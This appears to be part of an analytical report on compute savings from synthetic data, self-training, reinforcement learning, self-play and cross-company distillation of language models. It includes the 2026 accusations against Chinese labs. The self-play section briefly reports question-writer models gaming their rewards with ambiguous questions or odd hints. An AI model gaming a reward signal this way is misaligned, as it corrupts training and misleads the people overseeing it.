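STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), from 2022, is an early example of retraining a model on its own checked answers. If the model failed a problem, STaR gave it the correct answer and prompted it to reason backwards. STaR then trained the original model on these solutions and the ones the model had got right unaided. ReST-EM, from 2023, treats this process as a simple form of reinforcement learning that alternates between collecting a fixed batch of correct answers and training on it.

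Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, tested a minimal version of this retraining. Small Gemma models wrote ten solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained each model on 2,000 of its correct solutions, no more than one per problem. They replaced the data in every round, so the gains can't come from a growing dataset.

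| Round | 2 billion parameters, solved in one attempt | Solved within 20 attempts | 9 billion parameters, solved in one attempt | Solved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 76.0% | 66.4% | 88.4% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% | not reported | not reported |

The first round produced two thirds of the smaller model's gain and over 90% of the larger one's. With 500 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points, so the last rounds may have added nothing. Part of the first round's gain may also come from formatting, because the test accepted an answer only if its format matched.

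The loop used about 12 times as much compute to write solutions as to train on them. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so ten solutions to each make 75,000, and the model trained on 2,000 of these. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes 6. Both steps used a tiny amount of compute compared with pretraining.

After training, the 9-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 78% that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had scored before the same training. On this test, the smaller model could replace one that uses about eight times as much compute per token. But the training raised the Llama model to 91%, so the larger model kept most of its lead.

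With 2,000 examples, training on solutions written by people raised the 2-billion-parameter model to only 45.5% in one attempt, compared with 52.5% for training on its own solutions. Within 20 attempts, however, the best result was 85.6%, after training on 6,000 human solutions. That lead is small, but it would make sense if training on its own solutions mainly makes a model's answers more reliable, while it also learns something new from human ones.

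### When the model checks itself

Without known answers, a developer can ask the model to judge its own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps before any retraining. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers the model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. Their relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and filtering raises this to 68%, the gap is 8 points and the relative gap is 8/40, or 20%.

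Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model check every answer once. When the model reasoned about an answer before scoring it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The relative gap did not follow this trend under some other ways of checking, and the absolute gap did not follow it even with reasoned scores. Qwen-2, for instance, gained 2.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 72 billion.

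Benchmark errors don't reliably fall as a power of compute, so the relative gap can't be reliably converted into a compute multiplier. If they did, removing a fixed share of the errors would be equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor. A growing relative gap would then mean a growing factor, which would make self-checking a substitute for compute in the strongest sense. Song and colleagues also did not subtract the compute used for 128 answers and 128 checks.

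The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it was below one point at every model size, probably because a model that can't produce the right answer can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, but their gains were large. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points.

Repeating the cycle soon stopped helping. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. A larger model may therefore gain more from one round of self-checking, but there is no sign that it can keep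 improving for more rounds than a smaller one.

### More samples from a cheaper generator

A model can learn from solutions written by a different model. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini et al., 2024) compared small and large generators on an equal compute budget. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 can write three solutions with the compute the 27-billion-parameter version needs for one. At the lower of two budgets, three samples from the small model solved 11% more of the MATH competition problems than one sample from the large model, and gave 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. But 7% more of the small model's accepted solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the check could not detect.

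Training on the small model's solutions still worked better. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy over training on the large model's solutions, so a 6% gain on 40% accuracy would be 2.4 points.

| Model trained on the solutions | MATH, 3 samples against 1 | MATH, 30 against 10 | GSM8K, 3 against 1 | GSM8K, 30 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
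| Gemma2, 9 billion | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Gemma2, 27 billion | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The last row matters most for developers of leading models, because the large model learned more from the small model's solutions than from its own. This seems to contradict Bao and colleagues' finding that imitating a weak teacher's text harms a strong student, but their student was far better than its teacher. The two Gemma models are closer in ability, and the check removed wrong answers.

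The smaller Gemma generator's advantage mostly shrank when the sampling budget was ten times larger. The advantage also depended on checking solutions against known answers. When the researchers left the solutions unfiltered or had a language model judge them instead, the larger generator became slightly better. Results on programming tasks were mixed.

Bansal and colleagues found much larger gains with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared training on 35 Flash solutions per problem with training on one Pro solution, at the same total price. The Flash solutions improved the three trained models by 11–32% more. Even five Flash solutions per problem, at about 15% of the price, gave better results than one Pro solution. But Google has not published the sizes of these models, so the comparison is by price, and the compute ratio may be quite different. One Pro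 solution per problem is also a weak baseline, because any problem Pro got wrong is left out of the training data.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards turns the loop into a continuous process. The model updates after every batch instead of after a full round, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the most common form, called group relative policy optimization. For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, each of which scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for a solution is

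(score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes every token of a right solution more likely, including any mistakes in it, whereas on-policy distillation scores each token separately. If all 16 are wrong, every signal is zero and the compute used to generate them is wasted. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would produce a right solution in fewer than 2% of groups of 16.

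Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how performance grows with this kind of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct solutions on held-out problems, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

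The best recipe had a ceiling of about 61%. With a curve steepness of 2, close to the fitted value, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute, and going from 90% to 99% takes 3.3 times as much again. Most design choices changed how fast the model approached the ceiling, which changes the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. A few changed the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. No amount of compute would bring a recipe with a 52% ceiling to 60%. Some methods that looked better with little compute also had lower ceilings, so short tests are unreliable.

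Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, beat the 8-billion-parameter model's result with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. This comparison excludes pretraining compute, which may cancel out the saving.

It is hard to predict where a curve will level off. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) presents the S-shaped curve alongside another fitted law, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the logarithm of compute rises, with no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale and found that both fitted the first 200 steps of training almost equally well. When training continued to 350 steps, a run on mathematics followed the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off.

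Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, asked how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess because the correct move in a puzzle is known and small models can learn the game. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by a fixed amount, which grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

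So the gain from reinforcement learning grew with pretraining in these tests. A developer who cut back on pretraining would have gained less from every later step, so reinforcement learning did not replace pretraining. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on mathematics when they compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds at the size of leading models.

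### New ability or greater reliability

Reinforcement learning raises the chance that a single answer is right, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With many attempts, the original models matched or beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues concluded that such training mostly makes a model's existing reasoning more reliable.

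Retraining can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. It averages about 26% on a single attempt, and in 1,024 attempts it almost certainly solves both. Training then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%. The single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the average over 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 55%, because the model now usually misses the second problem.

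Nvidia's ProRL argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip hours, and reported that the model developed solution strategies the original did not have.

The latest results support parts of both positions. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, as Yue and colleagues had found, training increased the number of problems solved in one attempt but reduced the number solved in 1,024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original models rarely solved, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set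 reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

They also compared how the Qwen model reached its answers before and after training. The average number of different approaches it used per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new ability, since an approach that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has.

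Shen and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning on chess models depended on puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, training strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts barely changed except in the smallest model, and more pretraining often raised it more than reinforcement learning did.

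Lucky guesses can inflate success rates when a model gets so many attempts. Answers to the AIME problems, which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison.

Most of the measured gain from this training looks like reliability, meaning that models more consistently solve problems they could already solve sometimes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a plausible reason. When a model never solves a problem, it has no successful reasoning to learn from, so the training needs some outside structure before it can reach that problem. I still think the claim that this training never adds ability is too strong.

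More reliable answers still save compute. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 10% to 50%, a system with a perfect checker needs two attempts on average instead of ten. Without a checker, the original model's rare correct answers are of little use because nobody can pick them out. But the saving can't exceed the number of attempts that training removes, and it is limited to tasks like those in training. Cheng and colleagues' models always improved at mathematics but got better at some other tasks and worse at others.

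### Models that set their own problems

A fixed problem set eventually runs out of problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Self-play replaces the set with a model that writes new problems. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes two early systems. Absolute Zero writes tasks based on programs and runs code to check their difficulty and solutions. R-Zero writes mathematics questions, rewards the question writer when the solver is uncertain, and penalises repetitive questions.

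Running a program gives the correct answer no matter how often the solver is wrong. Rewarding a question writer for the solver's uncertainty is less reliable, because the solver can also be uncertain when a question is ambiguous or has no answer, and the writer can earn rewards by producing more of those questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which collapse was the normal outcome unless the system controlled what entered the training set and tied rewards to something real.

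Many of these systems improve for only a few rounds. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that R-Zero and a related system, G-Zero, peak in the second round and then decline. *G-Zero* (2026), which tests self-play on open-ended writing, reports that in a third round the trained model's answers had become so short that a filter rejected all 1,994 candidate training pairs. The paper attributes this partly to the question writer, which had learned to earn rewards with odd hints that no longer helped. Its results come from single runs, with an error of about 8 points on the two AIME tests.

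*R-Diverse* (2026) traces such declines to a loss of variety that the usual measures miss. A system may avoid repetition within one batch but return to the same questions in later rounds, or write questions that are worded differently but need the same skill. The compute then goes into practising what the model can already do.

J-Zero adds a judge that trains along with the question writer and the solver. The paper reports improvement in every round up to the tenth, with total gains of 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on others. This suggests that the early peak is not a fixed limit, but ten rounds are few, and the results come from the system's own developers. Some other systems bring in documents or labelled examples because a closed loop can't add information on its own, as *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) also argues.

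None of these results gives a compute multiplier for problems that models write for themselves. Calculating one would have to include the compute used to write the questions and attempt each one several times, including questions that turn out to be useless.

### Turning votes and search into training data

Training can also teach a model to produce in one call an answer that previously took more compute. The forum post *Phi-4*, about Microsoft's model of that name, argues that compute used to produce better answers now yields training data for later models. If training made a model's single answers as accurate as a vote among five, the model would need about a fifth of the vote's compute per question.

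Agent0, a self-play system that uses tools, treats the majority answer as correct during training. In multi-agent fine-tuning, a 2025 method, several copies of a model debate a question, and each copy then trains on separate data from the discussions, which helps keep their reasoning varied. The copies still work as a group after training, so the method does not remove the compute needed for interaction.

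Majority voting is a poor way to check answers to hard questions, where it can lower accuracy. Training a model on the majority answers would store their errors in its parameters.

Search in board games avoids this problem. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, used a network to suggest moves and judge positions. Before each move, a search explored many continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which the rules determined. Improving the network also improved the next search. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same in chess and other games.

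Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this process in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. According to the summary by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, playing strength grew predictably with training compute, and that relationship changed predictably with board size. Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until almost no search was left.

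That exchange saves compute overall only if the program plays enough games. If training takes T and all later search takes S, the extra training changes the total from T + S to 10T + S/15. The total falls only if S is more than about ten times T, which is more likely for a program that plays millions of games than for one that plays a few. Below that threshold, training less and searching more takes less compute.

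Zheng and colleagues found similar regularity in two single-player video games. They compared agents' scores on the same levels to give each agent an Elo rating, which predicts how often one player beats another. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, enough for the better agent to win about four times in five. The trend helped predict results at up to 100 times the compute. Average game scores were much harder to predict, and in one game the best model size at first fell as compute grew. The researchers therefore doubt that such trends exist in every environment.

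Open-ended tasks lack most of the features that make games suitable for training. A game gives an exact result using almost no compute, self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength, and even random play produces wins to learn from. A language model chooses among a huge number of possible texts, and Shen and colleagues point out that an untrained one would almost never earn a reward. It therefore has to start from pretraining on human text.

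Formal mathematics is probably the closest case to a game, because a proof checker can verify new theorems as strictly as a game's rules determine who wins. But someone replying to the *Phi-4* post objects that training can considerably improve performance on checkable tasks without making a model more capable in general. For an essay or a business plan, the quality of the judge limits how good the result of a longer search can be.

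## What developers report about using these methods

Developers report using both methods on a large scale. They seldom report how much compute the methods saved, because measuring that would require a second full-sized training run without the method, and developers don't publish such runs. The available evidence of savings is weaker and consists of comparisons on smaller models, estimates by outsiders, and claims by companies that accuse competitors of copying them.

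### Synthetic text in released models

In a Berkeley lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026) collected figures from several technical reports. He works on synthetic data at Nvidia, which sells chips used to generate it. The table combines his figures with those in *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), also from Nvidia, and the figure for GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

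| Model or dataset | Synthetic tokens | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024) | about 400 billion, 40% of the training mixture | New teaching text, including problems derived from existing code |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia, 2025) | 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion | Rewritten web pages |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v2 (Nvidia, 2025) | 340 billion | Code reviews, lessons, questions and answers, and programs translated into other languages |
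| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, 2025) | 500 billion | Reasoning |

Rewriting existing text produces the largest volume of synthetic data. Tramel argues that writing teaching text from scratch doesn't scale to trillions of tokens, because a developer has to decide what a model should know. The web already contains the knowledge, so a small model can restate it page by page. Tramel gives no total for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but cites a comparison in which training once on each of ten rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite. Generating ten rewrites takes ten times as much compute as generating one.

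Nemotron-CC is the best documented of these datasets. Su and colleagues sorted web pages into five quality levels and had Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, rewrite the worst and the best. The model restated the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. It made five versions of the best pages, including question-and-answer pairs and lists of facts. The researchers didn't have the time and resources to rewrite the middle levels.

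They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens too, so the two runs used about the same compute. The new model averaged 64.7 across ten tests, compared with 64.2 for Llama. Nearly all of that lead comes from MMLU, a general knowledge test, where it scored 70.3 and Llama scored 65.3. It did slightly worse than Llama on six of the other nine tests. MMLU is multiple-choice, and the rewrites included multiple-choice questions, so a familiar format may explain part of the gain.

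In shorter training runs of a trillion tokens, a high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC beat DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus, by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.1 points on average. But the subset differed from DCLM in its web pages as well as its synthetic questions. The full dataset matched DCLM on MMLU. Its main advantage is having four times as many unique natural tokens as DCLM, which helps a developer running out of text more than one short of compute.

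Tramel estimates that generating the 1.9 trillion tokens took 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset once. That counts only the tokens the rewriter generated. The rewriter also processed 403 billion tokens of low-quality pages once and 451 billion tokens of high-quality pages five times, which raises the total to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 36%. The share would be smaller if the model being trained were larger, and other developers can download the dataset for free. Tramel puts the cost at $46 to $87 per billion tokens, or roughly $90,000 to $165,000 for the dataset.

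Two comparisons that Tramel cites isolate the effect of synthetic data somewhat better. In SwallowCode, a 2025 project, training on rewritten code raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by 17 points over training on code that had only been filtered for quality. Several of the experiments on rewriting web text lacked such a filtered baseline. But the model that rewrote the code may have added programming knowledge of its own, in which case the gain is partly distillation.

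In the other comparison, Akter and colleagues (2025) made reasoning data 20% of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining mixture. Its coding score rose from 40.9% to 49.9%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 32.4% on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, while a model without the early reasoning data scored 13.2%. Tramel concludes that the benefit compounds through later training. That may be right, but the two gains come from different tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

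Datasets for post-training are much smaller but have grown quickly. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* puts Stanford's Alpaca (2023) at about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (2024) at about 500 million and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) at about 10 billion. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that its fine-tuning data was 20 billion tokens.

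The size of a dataset is a poor guide to the compute used to make it. Lambert writes that the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU hours for synthetic data, some of them on the Frontier supercomputer. FinePhrase, with 486 billion rewritten tokens, took only about 14,700 GPU hours, though on different chips. One reason is probably that much synthetic-data work, as Lambert describes, generates many tokens to produce a few good training examples.

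### The dispute over copying commercial models

Some developers generate synthetic data with a competitor's model. In February 2026 two American companies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI also said that Chinese developers' methods were becoming more elaborate, with generation, data cleaning and preference training in one pipeline.

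Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. The exchanges focused on coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting exchanges, and MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

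Anthropic's later counts are much higher. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba were responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives further figures from a report Anthropic published in September.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February statement | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
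|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

The counts cover only Claude, over periods of different lengths. They come from Anthropic, which competes with the developers it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic uses the accusations to defend those limits, arguing that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips.

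In April the White House accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

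None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claims that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, and its spokesman dismissed the September one as an attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

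American companies are divided too. In July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, defending distillation as an essential technique, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The signatories wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful extraction instead of broad restrictions. Several of them profit from the spread of open models, by selling hardware or by releasing and hosting the models. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models, according to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026).

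Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* provides the broadest evidence of ordinary practice in China, drawing on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a third project, researchers used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such groups.

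These projects were public and much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges, and distillation is not illegal in itself. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal for developers short of compute was that they could keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it many times.

### How much the copied answers helped

In the Interconnects post, Lambert used Anthropic's February counts to estimate how many tokens the companies collected. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion, which he considered enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and he expected their effect to be negligible. Lambert builds open models that rely on synthetic data, so he has an interest in keeping distillation legal.

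His estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange. According to Caixin Global, the American agencies wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests closer to a thousand tokens each. At that length, the two companies would have collected about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Even 400 billion would be under 3% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1. So if the copying saved much compute, that was because the answers contained the results of the teacher's compute-intensive training, not because they replaced much of the student's pretraining.

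The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's best-known efficiency claim, a training cost of $5.6 million, saying it excludes the cost of data acquired through distillation. The answers themselves probably cost little. At $15 per million tokens, for example, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other American models, which the agencies say it also targeted. The $5.6 million figure also excludes a larger cost, the compute used to train those American models, which no single developer of a student model could have paid for.

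Writing in July, Sokhansanj cited DeepSeek as a reason to doubt the importance of distillation, because its models were among the strongest in China even though it had far fewer recorded exchanges with Claude than Moonshot AI or MiniMax. Anthropic's count of 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July, about 80 times the February total, weakens this argument for DeepSeek's later models but does less to explain the ones it had already released. Sokhansanj's main conclusion, that nobody has measured how much distillation contributes, still holds.

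An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert argues in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the effect is shrinking. Developers mainly use copied answers to start teaching a model a new skill. They then have to generate more data, filter it and run extensive reinforcement learning, in which most of the compute goes into the model's own attempts. Another company's model can't supply those attempts. On-policy distillation learns from a model's own attempts, but it needs the teacher's token probabilities, and Lambert notes in the earlier post that commercial providers don't expose the information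 this kind of training requires. The large savings measured for that method therefore don't apply to copying a commercial model.

According to Caixin Global, the agencies allege that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, so somebody did collect such data, but it remains unclear whether they did so early enough to affect Kimi K3.

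Anthropic's countermeasures may provide a better test of how much the Chinese developers rely on copied answers. In October the company said that, in early results, the countermeasures had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90–99%, according to EconoTimes. If copied answers are the core of the developers' method, their next models should fall behind unless they find another model to copy. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, mostly for the smaller independent companies.

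A developer with money but too few chips can buy answers from another company's model as a substitute for owning compute. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", and his own team used cloud credits for Olmo 3 in much the same way. But much of the saving exists because the provider has used its own compute to train the teacher model and generate the answers.

### Chinese models as teachers

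Developers of open models increasingly train on the output of Chinese models rather than American ones. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026) examined 27 widely used open post-training datasets. American models, mostly OpenAI's GPT models, generated 82% of the 2023 data. Chinese models, led by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, generated 98% of the 2025 data. DeepSeek-R1 became the usual source of reasoning data after its release in January 2025.

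The 98% is a share of data rows, which may be short instructions or long reasoning traces, and one dataset dominates it. Without Nvidia's Nemotron, the largest of the 11 datasets from 2025, the Chinese share is 88%. If Chinese models generated all of Nemotron, these two percentages imply that it contains roughly five sixths of the year's rows. Nine of the 11 datasets drew on Chinese models. The figure covers only published post-training datasets, not pretraining text or data that companies keep private.

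Licensing probably explains part of the change. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, whereas developers can legally train on output from many open Chinese models. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, cites Thinking Machines Lab, which pretrained its model Inkling independently but used text from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. Quality also matters. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open projects have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers.

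If Moonshot AI did train on Claude's answers, some of what Claude learned may have reached Inkling through Kimi. That would make it even harder to work out how much compute went into any one model.

### Suleyman and Morcos

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Semafor that distillation is a shortcut that often leads to a dead end, because the developer has filled the model with "somebody else's knowledge". He said Microsoft was building its own models with "zero distillation". Semafor's journalist adds that distillation can produce good small models for specific tasks, but that models built on distilled data eventually fall behind on general tasks. Suleyman has a commercial reason to hold this view because Microsoft is trying to become independent of other developers and its models compete with cheap open ones.

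Busbridge and colleagues' distillation law supports part of his argument, since the student's advantage disappears with enough training. But students can also overtake their teachers, as they did in Bao and colleagues' tests. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a period, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

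Semafor also cites as evidence that demand for the most advanced models has grown much faster than demand for open ones. This doesn't show that distillation has reached a limit, because customers may prefer commercial models for other reasons, such as reliability.

Microsoft's "zero distillation" policy describes only how it trains its new models, and Suleyman's remarks don't rule out synthetic data from Microsoft's own systems. The company signed the July letter in defence of distillation, and about 40% of the training mixture for its Phi-4 model was synthetic.

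In a 2025 WBUR radio interview, *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?*, Ari Morcos, the chief executive of DatologyAI, said that synthetic data is useful as long as it reflects reality and a developer has produced it deliberately. He warned against training on model-written text that ends up on the web by accident. He also argued that developers have used up most public text but use it badly. For example, the web contains many summaries of *Hamlet*, and a model needs only some of them. He added that a model, like a pupil, learns most from material slightly beyond its current ability.

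Morcos, whose company sells data curation, estimated that better use of existing data could still bring a hundredfold improvement. He gave no measurement to support this. The speed-ups his company reported for BeyondWeb are far smaller, but they don't refute his estimate, which covers every form of curation, including removing duplicates and choosing the order of the material.

Suleyman and Morcos disagree less than they seem to, because Suleyman is talking about knowledge taken from another company's model and Morcos mainly about making better use of existing documents. The Nemotron-CC paper makes the same distinction, stating that the rewriter isn't used as a store of knowledge. In practice the two overlap, because some of the benefit that Roberts and colleagues measured probably came from the rewriter's existing knowledge of code.

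### Groups of agents in production

Developers have published much less about how they use model-to-model interaction in their products. The best-known account is Anthropic's 2025 description of the research feature in its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the search and gives parts of it to several subagents, which work in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test.

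Anthropic reported that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, so the system used just under four times as many as a single agent. That is close to the overhead that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured for groups with a coordinator. The compute used depends on how many of the tokens came from the smaller model.

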